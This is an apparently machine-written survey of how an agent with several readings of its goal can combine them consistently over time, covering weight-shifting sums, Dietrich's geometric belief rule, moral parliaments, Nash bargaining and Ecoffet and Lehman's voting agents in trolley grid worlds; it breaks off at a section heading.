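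The conflict comes from how the mother ranks two plans she could make before the flip. Under the fair plan, Abigail gets the treat if the coin lands heads and Benjamin gets it if it lands tails. Under the other plan, Benjamin gets it either way. The plans differ only if the coin lands heads. Once it has, a forward-looking mother who doesn't mind which child gets the treat is indifferent between them. Dynamic consistency then requires her to be indifferent before the flip as well, but she strictly prefers the fair plan. She therefore has to give up her preference for a coin flip, the forward-looking rule, or dynamic consistency.

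*Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics* (Hammond, 1992) developed this kind of argument into a general theorem about decision trees, which set out every choice and chance event in order. A rule must specify the acceptable actions at every choice point in every finite tree, and it must recommend the same actions in the rest of a tree as it would if the rest were the whole problem. Only consequences may matter, and small changes in probability must not cause sudden jumps in its recommendations.

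Hammond adds two conditions about individuals. The rule may depend on each person's chances of each personal outcome, but not on how one person's outcomes are correlated with another's. If a decision affects only one person, the social rule must agree with the rule for that person's welfare. This second condition serves the same function as the Pareto principle. Any rule that meets all these conditions maximises the expected value of a sum of individual welfare functions.

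This result derives Harsanyi's formula without assuming that the group maximises expected utility, but it does assume that everyone accepts the stated probability of each chance event. The published version of the paper, Hayashi (2016), describes stronger results by Zuber and by Mongin and Pivato. They show that if a group respects the Pareto principle, is dynamically consistent, and ranks final outcomes the same way whichever event has occurred, then the individuals must all have the same beliefs and maximise expected utility, and the group must add up their utilities.

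Hammond also answers examples like the mother's by describing consequences more fully. "Abigail gets the treat after a fair flip" is a different consequence from "Abigail gets the treat because her mother chose her". If the mother values the fair procedure itself, she can keep her word without inconsistency. But the description of the outcome then includes the past, so an agent using this approach must still remember whether it has already flipped the coin.

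### How a consistent sum must change its weights

Hayashi accepts dynamic consistency but rejects the requirement to be forward-looking, at least for decisions on behalf of a group. Miyagishima (2023) similarly holds that ignoring history can be desirable in individual decisions even when it isn't desirable in social ones. An agent with several readings is a single decision-maker with a group's problem, so it can't assume that the rule for individuals applies.

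Consistency alone rules out very little, because anyone can be consistent by mechanically following an old plan. Hayashi gives the example of someone with a cake who wants a double portion today and equal portions every day after that. On each later day, they still want equal portions from then on. They never depart from the plan, but it is absurd, because if being "today" justified a double portion on the first day, it should also justify one on the second.

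Hayashi therefore also requires the ranking to keep the same general form after each piece of evidence, though its weights may change. Some attractive principles fail this test. Suppose the mother maximises the lower of the two children's expected utilities. Before the flip, this rule treats the children alike. If she stays consistent after Abigail wins, her calculation still includes the half chance that Benjamin had, so swapping the children's names now changes the answer.

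The theorem assumes at least three parties whose utilities are comparable. It also assumes that the group respects unanimous preferences, with each party judging by their own beliefs, and that parties unaffected by a choice don't influence it. Finally, it assumes that adding a uniform amount to everybody's utility, on scales that may differ between the parties, doesn't change the ranking. Two kinds of rule satisfy these assumptions and remain consistent.

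One is the weighted sum. Let aᵢ be party i's weight and pᵢ(E) the probability that party i gave to an event E. Before anybody knows whether E will happen, the sum splits into two parts:

Σᵢ aᵢEᵢ[Uᵢ] = Σᵢ aᵢpᵢ(E) · Eᵢ[Uᵢ | E] + Σᵢ aᵢpᵢ(not E) · Eᵢ[Uᵢ | not E]

Once E has happened, no remaining choice affects the second part. To rank the remaining options as it did at the start, the group must maximise the first part, so its new weights must be

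aᵢ′ = aᵢpᵢ(E) / Σⱼ aⱼpⱼ(E)

This is Critch's weight-shifting formula. Hayashi derived it by requiring that rankings agree over time, while Critch started from policies that nobody could improve on.

Weight shifting is only partly forward-looking. The weighted sum doesn't depend on what each party would have received if E had not happened, but it must depend on which event occurred. In the cake example, nothing is uncertain once the robot has seen the colour, yet who gets the cake still depends on that colour. Hayashi proved that no consistent rule of either kind can avoid this dependence when beliefs differ.

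### Equality requires a memory of what did not happen

The other kind of rule leaves room for a concern about equality. It ranks plans by

−Σᵢ aᵢ · exp(−λᵢEᵢ[Uᵢ])

where λᵢ is positive. The exponential makes an extra unit of expected utility count for less when a party already expects a lot, and a larger λᵢ makes this effect stronger. Splitting each expectation between E and not-E, as before, gives the new weights and the new values of λ:

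aᵢ′ is proportional to aᵢ · exp(−λᵢ · pᵢ(not E) · Eᵢ[Uᵢ | not E])

λᵢ′ = λᵢ · pᵢ(E)

A party that would have done well if E had not happened now has less weight.

The same formulas can explain the mother's refusal, although the theorem assumes at least three parties. Suppose the treat is worth 1 to either child, the children start with equal weights, and λ is 2. Before the flip, giving the treat to one child scores −½(e⁻² + 1), or about −0.57, while flipping the coin scores −e⁻¹, or about −0.37, so she flips. If Abigail wins, Benjamin's half chance of winning multiplies his weight by e⁻¹. The weights become about 0.73 for Abigail and 0.27 for Benjamin, and λ falls to 1. Giving the treat to Abigail now scores about −0.54, while flipping again scores about −0.61, so the mother's present ranking also supports keeping to the original plan.

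Past events affect the weights in the same way. Hayashi uses Aesop's fable of the ant and the grasshopper, who each begin the summer with two units of food. The ant eats one and stores the other, while the grasshopper eats both. If they split the stored unit equally in winter, the ant gets 1.5 units in total and the grasshopper gets 2.5, which nobody concerned with equality would have planned. Suppose a unit is worth 1 to either of them at any time, nobody discounts the future, and their starting weights and values of λ are equal. A consistent rule of the exponential kind then gives the whole stored unit to the ant, so each gets 2. Similarly, an agent that has spent all summer on one reading of its goal would give the other reading more weight in winter.

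This concern for equality fades as the agent learns, because each observation multiplies λᵢ by a probability. After ten fair coin flips, λᵢ is 1/1,024 of its original value. By then, unless the stakes have grown, the agent is close to maximising a weighted sum whose weights reflect what each party has already received or missed.

Likelihoods still matter when beliefs differ. After E, one more unit of expected utility for party i adds roughly

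aᵢ · λᵢ · pᵢ(E) · exp(−λᵢEᵢ[Uᵢ])

to the score, where Eᵢ[Uᵢ] is what the party expected from the whole plan before the evidence. An agent that cares about equality therefore has to keep two records, of how well each reading predicted the evidence and of what each reading would have gained in events that didn't happen. The second record could be very demanding. It requires the agent to know what its policy would have done after observations it never made. The agent also needs utilities on comparable scales, which Nash's rule does not.

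If the agent discards these records and applies its original formula again, every reading can end up worse off. Gustafsson, in *Ex-Ante Prioritarianism Violates Sequential Ex-Ante Pareto*, criticises a family of rules that adjust each person's expectation to give priority to the worse off and then add up the results. Suppose the library agent adds the square roots of the two expected gains. If it plans before the coin flip, it chooses the same policy as under Nash's rule, which gives each reading an expected gain of 5. If it waits until after the flip, it spends 10/11 of its time on the reading with more to gain and 1/11 on the other. Each reading's expected gain is then about 4.59. The loss is much smaller than under Nash's rule, where waiting reduces the expected gain to 2.75, but the agent could still have avoided it by planning.

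### Readings that discount the future differently

Differences in patience create a similar problem, as in Pitis's example of work and play. Zuber's *The aggregation of preferences: can we ignore the past?* (2011) and Jackson and Yariv's *Collective Dynamic Choice: The Necessity of Time Inconsistency* (2015) consider people who discount future utility at different constant rates. If a group of such people always respects its members' unanimous preferences and applies the same time-independent ranking at every date, it can be dynamically consistent only by following one person's preferences.

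The impossibility depends on the ranking staying the same at every date. *On the time consistency of collective preferences* (Alcalá, 2016) distinguishes this condition from consistency. A ranking is *stationary* if it doesn't change when all the options are delayed by the same amount. An agent that uses the same ranking at every date is consistent only if that ranking is stationary, but an agent whose ranking may vary with the date can be consistent without stationarity. Alcalá credits Millner and Heal with a rule for changing the weights over time that is consistent and doesn't make one person a dictator.

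Hayashi's version of the weighted sum uses the same remedy as Pitis's example. After t steps, the weight of a party with discount factor βᵢ is proportional to aᵢβᵢᵗ. Unlike likelihoods, which depend on evidence, these weights depend only on how long ago the agent made its plan, so an agent that lost track of when it made the plan would not know how to combine its readings.

Time lotteries, in which the date of a reward is uncertain, lead to the same difficulty. According to *Monotone additive statistics* (2021), a group that satisfies the Pareto principle and maximises expected discounted utility must have the same preferences as one of its members. The paper avoids this by allowing the group a wider class of preferences over time.

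Another response is to weaken the Pareto principle. Mononen (2024), in *Dynamically Consistent Intergenerational Welfare*, considers streams of utility in which each period belongs to a different generation. The rule must favour any change that helps some generation and harms none, but it need not follow every preference that the different discount rates have in common. In one version, the rule uses a range of discount factors, from δ₁ to δ₂, and values a stream by

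V(x₀, x₁, …) = min over δ of [(1 − δ)x₀ + δV(x₁, x₂, …)]

One rule uses whichever discount factor gives the lowest value at each date. It is consistent and needs no memory, but it can reject an option that is better at every discount factor in the range. Suppose the range is 0.5 to 0.9, and compare a single payment of 10 in the second period with a steady stream of 0.7 in every period. On a scale where the stream is worth 0.7, the payment is worth 2.5 at a constant discount factor of 0.5, 0.9 at a constant factor of 0.9, and something in between at the factors between them, so it is always worth more than the stream. But the rule uses 0.5 in the first period and 0.9 in the second, which values the payment at only 0.5, so it chooses the stream.

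### Merging the beliefs into one Bayesian agent

Weakening the Pareto principle also helps when the readings have different beliefs. In *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich, 2021), the group has a single utility function and a single set of probabilities, which it updates by Bayes' rule. The utility function is a weighted sum of the members' utility functions. The probability of each state s is proportional to a weighted geometric mean of the members' probabilities,

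p₁(s)^b₁ × p₂(s)^b₂ × … × pₙ(s)^bₙ

where the weights bᵢ add up to one and can differ from the weights on utility. Dietrich calls this the *linear-geometric rule*.

The advantage of the geometric mean is that updating before or after combining gives the same result. When member i learns that E is true, the member divides the probability of every state in E by pᵢ(E). This divides the geometric mean for each of those states by the same number, which cancels when the group rescales its probabilities to add up to one.

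Dietrich illustrates this with a version of the two gentlemen's duel in which the second gentleman may have a better weapon. Both men have equal weight.

| Beliefs (rounded) | First is stronger and wins | Second is stronger and wins | Second has the better weapon and wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| First gentleman | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Second gentleman | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
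| Geometric mean, rescaled | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.37 |

The geometric means are √(0.85 × 0.15) = 0.357, √(0.05 × 0.15) = 0.087 and √(0.10 × 0.70) = 0.265, before dividing by their total of 0.708. Both gentlemen value winning at 1, but the first values losing at −5 and the second values it at 0. With equal weights, the group values a win for the first at 0.5 and a win for the second at −2. Not fighting is worth 0.

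Now the gentlemen learn that the second does not have a better weapon. If the group updates its geometric mean, the probability that the first wins becomes 0.357/(0.357 + 0.087), or about 0.80. If the gentlemen update separately, the first puts his probability of winning at 0.94 and the second puts it at 0.5, and the rescaled geometric mean of these beliefs is again 0.80. Either way, the duel is worth about 0.01 to the group, so they should fight.

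With the arithmetic mean, the result depends on whether the group averages its members' beliefs before or after updating. If it averages first, updating raises the first gentleman's chance to 0.50/0.60, or 0.83, and the duel is worth 0.08. If the members update first, their average is only 0.72 and the duel is worth −0.19. A group that planned to fight if there was no better weapon would therefore abandon the plan if it averaged its members' beliefs afresh after every observation.

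Dietrich proved that, when members' values stay fixed, only linear-geometric rules meet three conditions. The group must update by Bayes' rule when everybody learns the same thing, small changes in members' beliefs must not cause sudden jumps in the group's preferences, and when members with identical beliefs are all indifferent between two options, the group must be too. The theorem doesn't hold with exactly two states, where learning that one is false leaves nothing uncertain. If members' values can change, the weights may depend on those values but not on beliefs.

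The rule violates the full ex ante Pareto principle. Before they learn about the weapon, the first gentleman expects 0.10 from the duel and the second expects 0.85, so both want to fight. The group values the duel at −0.74 and refuses. This seems a minor drawback, since the agreement is spurious and an arithmetic group would refuse too.

But the geometric rule can also reject a bet that every model supports, even when they all give the relevant event the same probability. Suppose two models each give an option a 60% chance of success. One gives 59% to success by a first route and 1% to success by a second, and the other reverses these figures. The geometric mean of 0.59 and 0.01 is 0.077, so after rescaling, the combined probability of success is about 28%. An even bet on success then has a negative expected value for the group, though its expected value is positive under both models.

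Like Mongin and Pivato, Dietrich rejects the restricted Pareto condition, because people can agree about probabilities for contradictory reasons. They may all believe that Brexit will harm the British economy, some because they think government advisers correctly predicted harm, and others because they think the advisers wrongly denied it. For an agent with two models, though, a fall from 60% to 28% looks excessive, because the chance of success is 60% if either model is right.

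### Why updated beliefs are not enough

Yang (2024), in *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation*, argues that when people start with different beliefs, it is a mistake to require that updating and combining give the same result in either order. Suppose there may be no outbreak of a disease, a mild one or a severe one. Alice assigns these outcomes probabilities of 0.9, 0.1 and 0, and Bob assigns them 0, 0 and 1. After both learn that there is an outbreak, Alice is certain that it is mild and Bob is certain that it is severe.

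A decision-maker who sees only these updated beliefs, and trusts Alice and Bob equally, will think a mild and a severe outbreak equally likely. But Alice gave an outbreak only a 10% chance and Bob gave it 100%, so the news should reduce confidence in Alice. Averaging their original forecasts gives probabilities of 0.45 for no outbreak, 0.05 for a mild one and 0.5 for a severe one. Updating this average on the news of an outbreak gives a severe outbreak a probability of 0.5/0.55, or about 91%.

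Dietrich's rule can't combine these forecasts, because every state has zero probability under one of them, and Dietrich's theorem excludes such cases. To see how the rule differs from averaging, suppose the forecasts are slightly less extreme, with Alice's at (0.90, 0.09, 0.01) and Bob's at (0.01, 0.01, 0.98). After news of an outbreak, the probability that it is mild is about 46% if the agent averages the updated beliefs, 23% under the geometric rule, and 9% if the agent averages first and then updates. The geometric result depends on Alice's and Bob's present beliefs, but not on how well either predicted the outbreak.

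Yang proposes a weaker requirement. The order should make no difference if the parties already agreed on the probability of every state that the evidence rules out. In that case they also gave the evidence the same probability, so it doesn't indicate who is the better forecaster. Yang shows that, among rules satisfying two unanimity conditions and the usual independence condition of expected utility theory, the weaker requirement holds exactly when the group uses a weighted arithmetic mean with fixed weights.

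Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2025), in *Consensus in Motion*, prove a related result for groups that learn only about matters on which they already agree. In their example, three people all give a 70% chance that an ageing population is straining health care and pensions, but they disagree about whether the country needs new immigration policies. If they learn that the strain is real, the group's probability that new policies are needed is about 67%, whether they update before or after combining their probabilities.

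With the stronger requirement, Yang proves an impossibility result. Suppose there are at least four states, and the decision-maker and all the experts have the same utility function. Suppose also that the decision-maker must prefer an option whenever all the experts do, and must value an option more highly if every expert comes to expect more from it. If the order of updating and combining is never to matter, the decision-maker must then always adopt the beliefs of one particular expert. Dietrich avoids this dictatorship by dropping the first unanimity condition, as the 60% example shows.

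Yang notes that a decision-maker might have good reason to do that. Suppose some experts are certain an antique is valuable for one reason and others are certain it is valuable for another. They agree that it is valuable, but their sharp disagreement about why may make one doubt them all. An agent that distrusts all its models in this way probably needs another model, since a geometric mean of the existing ones doesn't identify what they have missed.

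Yang's objection matters more for a single agent than for a committee whose members report only their current opinions. The agent has its models and its observations, so it can record the likelihoods. If it averages its models once and then updates by Bayes' rule, it stays consistent. In the duel, the first gentleman gave a probability of 0.9 that there was no better weapon and the second gave 0.3, so the weights on their beliefs should change from 1:1 to 3:1. The weighted average of their updated beliefs is then 0.75 × 0.944 + 0.25 × 0.5, or 0.83, the same as updating the group's original average.

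This method keeps the weights on the utility functions fixed, so it suits only an agent whose models have no bearing on which reading is correct.

### The rules compared

In the table, ex ante Pareto means the policy is Pareto-optimal by the readings' initial beliefs. A rule can count as forward-looking even if it uses past observations to form beliefs about the future. Concern for equality means a preference for balanced expected gains over lopsided ones with the same weighted total. All rows except the first allow for readings with different beliefs. The rows for sums and dictatorship assume that ties don't matter.

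| Rule | Ex ante Pareto | Dynamic consistency | Forward-looking | Concern for equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum with fixed weights, shared beliefs | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sum with fixed weights, each reading judged by its own beliefs | No | No | Yes | No |
| Sum with weight shifting (Critch, Hayashi) | Yes | Yes | Partly: needs past likelihoods, but not missed gains | No |
| Hayashi's exponential rule | Yes | Yes | No: needs likelihoods and missed gains | Yes, but it fades |
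| New Nash bargain after each observation | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Nash bargain struck once and kept | Yes | Only by commitment | No | Yes, at the start |
| Utilities added, beliefs averaged afresh each time | No | No | Yes | No |
| Utilities added, beliefs averaged once and then updated | Only for agreements based on shared probabilities | Yes | Yes | No |
| Dietrich's linear-geometric rule | Only if all beliefs are the same | Yes | Yes | No |
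| One reading decides everything | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

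## Moral parliaments and voting rules over a sequence of decisions

Philosophers have studied a closely related problem called *moral uncertainty*. A person who finds several moral theories plausible still has to act, even when the theories conflict. One popular proposal, *maximising expected choiceworthiness*, adds up how good an act is under each theory, weighted by the person's *credence* in that theory, which is the probability they give to its being right. This is a weighted sum like Harsanyi's, so it needs a common scale for the theories. A theory with almost no credence can also determine the choice if the stakes under that theory are high enough.

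To avoid these problems, several philosophers have proposed that a person decide by simulating a bargain or vote among the theories. The proposals can also apply to an agent with rival readings of its goal, if credence means the probability that a reading is correct. They work best when there is only one decision to make.

### The moral parliament

*Moral uncertainty* (Bostrom, 2009) describes an imaginary parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to a person's credence in it. The delegates bargain for one another's support on different issues, and the person does whatever the parliament votes for. In Bostrom's example, a person has 10% credence in total utilitarianism, which aims at the greatest total happiness, and 90% in egoism. This person would live selfishly but might donate some income to research on existential risks, because the utilitarian delegates would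 give up their influence on other issues to secure the donation.

Under majority rule, the utilitarians would have nothing to trade, since the other 90 delegates can win every vote without them. Bostrom therefore has the delegates believe that an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes, which makes every vote worth trading for. In fact, the option with the most votes always wins, so the person never acts on an unlikely theory by chance.

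Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, developed the model and gave the name *proportional chances voting* to the rule that the delegates believe is in use. In their example, Kira chooses between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. Of her 100 delegates, 40 count only human welfare and favour the pie, which she would enjoy most. Another 30 also count vertebrates and favour the linguine, 10 count all animals and accept only the curry, and 20 object only to pork. The largest party favours the pie, and 50 delegates find the linguine acceptable, but Newberry and Ord expect the curry to win because nobody strongly objects to it and the delegates who strongly object to another dish have a reason to make deals. This is a judgement about how the bargaining would go, since the model has no formula for it.

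The delegates' false belief is harder to maintain over many decisions. Newberry and Ord acknowledge that real delegates would eventually notice that the largest bloc always won, and they stipulate that imaginary ones don't. This stipulation is acceptable in a thought experiment, but if an agent had a separate learning process in place of each delegate, those processes would have the record of past votes, and a minority's votes would lose their trading value once the pattern became clear.

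Someone also has to decide how much to put to a vote at once. Kira's parliament could vote on one dinner, on a policy for all her dinners, or on every choice she will face. Smaller motions are easier to handle, but Newberry and Ord point out that separate votes can produce a sequence of decisions that is worse under every theory than another available sequence. If the parliament considers only one decision at a time, delegates can't concede a vote they care little about in return for one they care about more.

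Separate votes can also form a cycle. Suppose three theories each have a third of the delegates and rank three options, from best to worst, as A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two thirds of the delegates prefer C to A, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer A to B. An agent that starts with A and votes on one exchange at a time will swap A for C, C for B, and B for A. If the agent pays a small fee for each swap, it ends up with A again but less money, which is worse under every theory.

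A single vote on all decisions at once would prevent both problems, but nobody could work out its result. Newberry and Ord recommend using common sense about when to convene the parliament, and they don't settle when it may repeal an earlier decision.

Delegates could also trade votes across possible states of the world. Dai (2014), in *Is the potential astronomical waste in our universe too small to care about?*, considers delegates who don't yet know how much computation the universe can support. Those who care about the total value of the far future would give up votes in a small universe for votes in a large one, where more is at stake. If the universe turns out to be small, they have little say, even though the person's credence in their theory hasn't changed. The library agent made the same kind of bargain before the coin flip, but with hours instead of votes. The later post *Beyond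 Astronomical Waste* suggests that it might be rational to act as if the delegates had made this deal, but concedes that a total utilitarian may not accept the argument.

### Replacing the vote with a Nash bargain

The parliament leaves so much unspecified that it's often impossible to say what it would decide. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, made it precise by dropping the vote and using the Nash bargaining solution, with credences as bargaining powers. For two theories with credences p₁ and p₂, the person chooses the option that maximises

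(u₁ − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂ − d₂)^p₂

where (d₁, d₂) is again the disagreement point. When the credences are equal, this gives the ordinary Nash solution.

If one theory turns out to have two versions that rank everything alike, their exponents in the model add up, so the solution is the same as if they were one theory. The same would hold for an agent that found two versions of one reading.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt treat the disagreement point as a choice to be judged by its results. It could be the worst available outcome under each theory, a lottery in which each theory's chance of deciding everything equals its credence, or a fixed default such as doing nothing.

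Suppose there are only two options, each theory favours a different one, and the disagreement point is the worst result under each theory. The solution is then a lottery that picks each option with probability equal to the credence in the theory that favours it. If a third option is a good compromise, the solution can be that option instead of a lottery. For example, if the first two options score (1, 0) and (0, 1) under the two theories and the third scores (0.7, 0.7), the solution is the third option whenever the credence in each theory is between 0.3 and 0.7.

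However, the rule compares only expected values. If value rises in proportion to money, the rule rates dividing a donation equally between two charities the same as flipping a coin to decide which one gets it all. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to divide their donations would be just as happy to flip the coin.

### One large bargain or several small ones

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt found a more serious problem when there are two decisions. In their example, Jenny has to choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give $1 million to help homeless people or to reduce the risk of human extinction. She has equal credence in a utilitarian theory and in common-sense morality. Under the utilitarian theory, killing one is slightly better than letting two die, but reducing the risk of extinction is much better than helping the homeless. Under common-sense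 morality, helping the homeless is slightly better than reducing the risk of extinction, but killing one is much worse than letting two die. The pairs below give each combination's value under the utilitarian theory, then under common-sense morality.

| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce extinction risk | (10, −10) | (9, 9) |
| Help homeless people | (−9, −9) | (−10, 10) |

If Jenny bargains over both decisions together, with a disagreement point of (−10, −10), she lets two die and gives the money to reduce extinction risk. She follows each theory on the decision that matters more under that theory, and the result is worth 9 under both. If she bargains over the decisions separately, she flips a fair coin for each. All four combinations are equally likely, and the expected value is 0 under both theories.

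This happens for the same reason as in the library case after the coin flip. The Nash solution does not depend on the units in which each theory measures value, so a separate bargain over two options leaves out how much the other decision matters under the same theory.

Since nobody can bargain over a whole life at once, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt argue that a usable rule should give about the same answer when someone divides a large problem into smaller ones. They call this *small-world consistency*. A credence-weighted sum has this property if the theories treat the decisions as separable, but the Nash solution doesn't.

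Their 2019 draft tentatively concludes that bargaining is inferior to at least one version of the weighted sum. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant report in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (2025) that the published version calls bargaining neither obviously superior nor clearly inferior. They add that the weighted sum also has a small-worlds problem when it has to normalise the theories to create a common scale. If Jenny rescales each decision separately so that its two options are equally far apart under both theories, she gets a tie each time.

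The order of the decisions matters too. Suppose the library agent has no coin to flip and will work one day in the display hall and the next in the archive. As before, a full day in the hall is worth 10 under reading A and 1 under reading B, while a full day in the archive is worth 1 under A and 10 under B. The credences are equal and the disagreement point is zero.

| When the agent bargains | Gains (A, B) in the hall | Gains (A, B) in the archive | Total |
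|---|---|---|---|
| Once, over both days | (10, 0) | (0, 10) | (10, 10) |
| Separately, each morning | (5, 0.5) | (0.5, 5) | (5.5, 5.5) |
| Over both days, then afresh on the second morning | (10, 0) | (0.5, 5) | (10.5, 5) |

In the last row, the agent carries out the half of the deal that favours A, then forgets the deal and divides the archive day equally. This helps the reading whose important decision happens to come first.

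The agent can avoid this by keeping a running total of gains. On the second morning, if it counts the 10 that A has already gained, it maximises (10 + a) × b, where a and b are the gains still to come. This product is largest when the agent spends the whole day on B, as planned. A record of past gains is enough here because the agent knew in advance that both days would happen. If a coin toss had decided which day would happen, the agent would also have needed a record of missed gains, as under Hayashi's exponential rule.

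Kaczmarek and colleagues replace the parliament with a marketplace, in which each theory's representative starts with a share of the person's resources equal to the person's credence in that theory. If the representatives reach no deal, each spends its own share. In one example, Jane has equal credence in a theory that favours creating more people and one that favours creating fewer. If each representative spends half her money on the charity its theory favours most, one funds fertility treatment, the other funds contraception, and the effects cancel out. Giving everything to malaria prevention is better according to both theories, so the representatives agree to that. In the library example, each reading's representative would start with half of each day, worth 5.5 in total, and both would gain by trading half a day in one room for half a day in the other. They can make this trade only if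 they bargain over both days together.

Kaczmarek and colleagues propose *decisionism*, which limits the options in a bargain to the plans that the person can decide on now. Jenny can easily decide on both of her choices together, so she should. Nobody can decide today on a complete plan for the rest of their life, so a person's bargain stays fairly small. But the agent in Critch's theorem chooses a complete policy at the start, so decisionism would call for one bargain over everything. Decisionism still wouldn't settle whether the agent may bargain again later, because on the second morning the agent can choose a new plan for the archive.

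### What a change in credence does

In the Greaves and Cotton-Barratt bargaining model, each reading's implied weight is its credence divided by its gain, so the weight rises with credence and falls with gain. Evidence about what the goal means changes the credence, while evidence about the world can change the gain. One observation can change both if facts about the world are tied to what the goal means, as in the bakery example.

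In the display hall alone, if credence in A rises from 0.5 to 0.75, A's share of the day rises from one half to three quarters, which corresponds to A having 75 delegates instead of 50. If the credences stay equal but the agent learns that a full day would be worth 20 under A instead of 10, A's gain doubles and its implied weight halves, so the agent still divides the day equally.

When the agent bargains over both days at once, the same change in credence may have no effect. With a credence of 0.75 in A, separate bargains give A three quarters of each day, for total gains of 8.25 under A and 2.75 under B. The joint bargain still gives A the hall and B the archive, for a gain of 10 under each reading. A therefore does better under the joint bargain too, although it has three times as many delegates as B. The joint allocation doesn't change until credence in A passes 10/11, or about 0.91.

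An agent can also plan for changes in its credences. Suppose it has equal credence in A and B, and will work only in the hall. Before it starts, it will read a note from its designer that points to the correct reading 90% of the time. If the agent bargains only after reading the note, it will have credence 0.9 in the reading the note supports and will spend 90% of the day on that reading. If A is correct, the expected value under A is then 10 × (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) = 8.2. If B is correct, the expected value under B is 0.82.

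If the agent bargains before reading the note, it will plan to spend the whole day on whichever reading the note supports. The expected values are then 9 and 0.9, so each reading, if correct, does better than if the agent waits. Waiting produces a worse bargain even though the agent learns exactly what it expected to learn, so updating the number of delegates is not enough to make a parliament dynamically consistent. A credence-weighted sum would avoid this problem on a scale where a full day in the hall counts equally under both readings, because it would give the whole day to the reading the note supports.

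### Voting in trolley grid worlds

*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2020) was one of the earliest attempts to build these ideas into a learning agent. Ecoffet and Lehman trained agents on small grid worlds based on the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will hit X people unless the agent intervenes. In the classic version, the agent can step on a switch that diverts the trolley towards one bystander. The penalty under the utilitarian theory is the number of people harmed, while a *deontological* theory, which judges acts by rules, counts only harm that the agent causes.

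Their first scheme, *Nash voting*, is named after the Nash equilibrium and doesn't use Nash's bargaining solution. Each theory is represented by a separate neural network with a fixed budget of votes for the whole run. At each step, the networks cast votes for or against each action, the program multiplies each network's votes by the credence in its theory, and the agent takes the action with the highest total. A network can save unused votes for a more important decision, much as a delegate might trade votes over time.

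In the classic trolley problem, there was no later decision to save votes for, so both networks used their whole budgets, and the theory with more credence won however many people were on the track. When Ecoffet and Lehman made the agent face two trolley problems in a row without refilling the budgets, the networks saved some votes if the stakes in the first were low, and the number of people began to affect the outcome.

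Nash voting also failed to compromise. In another version of the trolley problem, the agent could push a large man onto the track, divert the trolley towards two people, or do nothing. These options were worth −1, −2 and −X under the utilitarian theory and −4, −1 and 0 under the deontological one. Diverting the trolley is a natural compromise when the credences are close and X is large, but apart from minor artefacts the agent always pushed the man or did nothing. It occasionally compromised when the networks had trained without knowing which theory they would face, because they could then vote less tactically.

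Their alternative, *variance voting*, doesn't let the networks vote tactically. The agent picks the action a that maximises

Σᵢ Cᵢ · (Qᵢ(s, a) − μᵢ(s)) / σᵢ

where Cᵢ is the credence in theory i, and Qᵢ(s, a) is the value under that theory of taking action a in state s and then following the joint policy. μᵢ(s) is the average of these values over the available actions. σᵢ measures how far the values typically spread around that average in the states the agent visits. The formula sets the scale of each theory over many decisions, so it can tell large stakes from small ones. It found the compromise in the three-option problem, and would find it for Jenny if she calculated σᵢ over both of her choices.

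One drawback is that an option nobody wants can change the result. Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" action worth −300 under the utilitarian theory and −10 under the deontological one. The agent never chose it, but in many cases it stopped diverting the trolley. A simplified calculation with one decision, equal credences and X spread evenly from 1 to 10 shows why. Without the doomsday action, the agent diverts the trolley when X is above about 6.2. Adding the action stretches the utilitarian scale so much that X would have to be above about 32, which is outside its range. Discovering a terrible new option partway through a task could therefore change an agent's decision about something unrelated.

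Another experiment shows how planning can fail when theories share control. A guard protected the large man, so the agent had to lie before it could push him. Lying alone makes no difference under the utilitarian theory and is wrong under the deontological one, so it is worse than doing nothing. Yet an agent trained by ordinary *Q-learning*, a standard method that values each action as if the best possible action will follow at every later step, often lied and then did not push the man. The utilitarian value of lying was calculated as if the push would follow, but the deontological theory won the next vote. Ecoffet and Lehman largely fixed this by calculating each theory's values from what the joint policy would really do next. The same correction is needed when combining readings of a goal, because an estimate of a plan's value under one reading is wrong if it ignores the influence that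 other readings will have later.

Variance voting can also fail to settle on a policy, because the scales depend on which states the agent visits, and the agent's choices depend on the scales. In one constructed example with two equally likely theories, taking either action at the start changes the scales so that the other action wins the vote, and the learning method switches between the two forever. A policy that chose each action half the time would be stable.

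Choosing a theory at random, in proportion to its credence, avoids some of these voting problems but becomes dangerous with repetition. Suppose a theory with a credence of 0.1% favours a disastrous action. If the agent chooses again at every step, the chance of choosing this theory at least once in 1,000 steps is about 63%. The agent could instead choose a complete policy in a single draw, but Ecoffet and Lehman note that every later change in credences would seem to require another draw. Their own schemes allow a designer to change the credences without retraining, because the networks are trained with many different credences.

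These experiments are weak evidence about how well the schemes would work in a capable agent with a long and varied task. No run contained more than two trolley problems, Ecoffet and Lehman trained each variant only once, and Nash voting was often unstable. But the effect of the doomsday action and the danger of repeated lotteries follow from the rules, so better training wouldn't remove them.

*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Pereira and colleagues, 2025) also addresses planning over sequences of actions. It defines a *Multi-Moral Markov Decision Process*, in which each theory can represent the situation in its own terms, such as numerical values for utilitarianism and duties for deontology. Its planning algorithm uses Sven-Ove Hansson's hypothetical retrospection, which judges a choice by how it would look in hindsight after each possible outcome. The paper tests the algorithm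 on a decision about whether to steal insulin for someone who needs it. A planner that compares complete sequences can rule out lying to the guard for no benefit, because doing nothing is at least as good under both theories and better under one.

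## The case for keeping to the policy and the case for renegotiating

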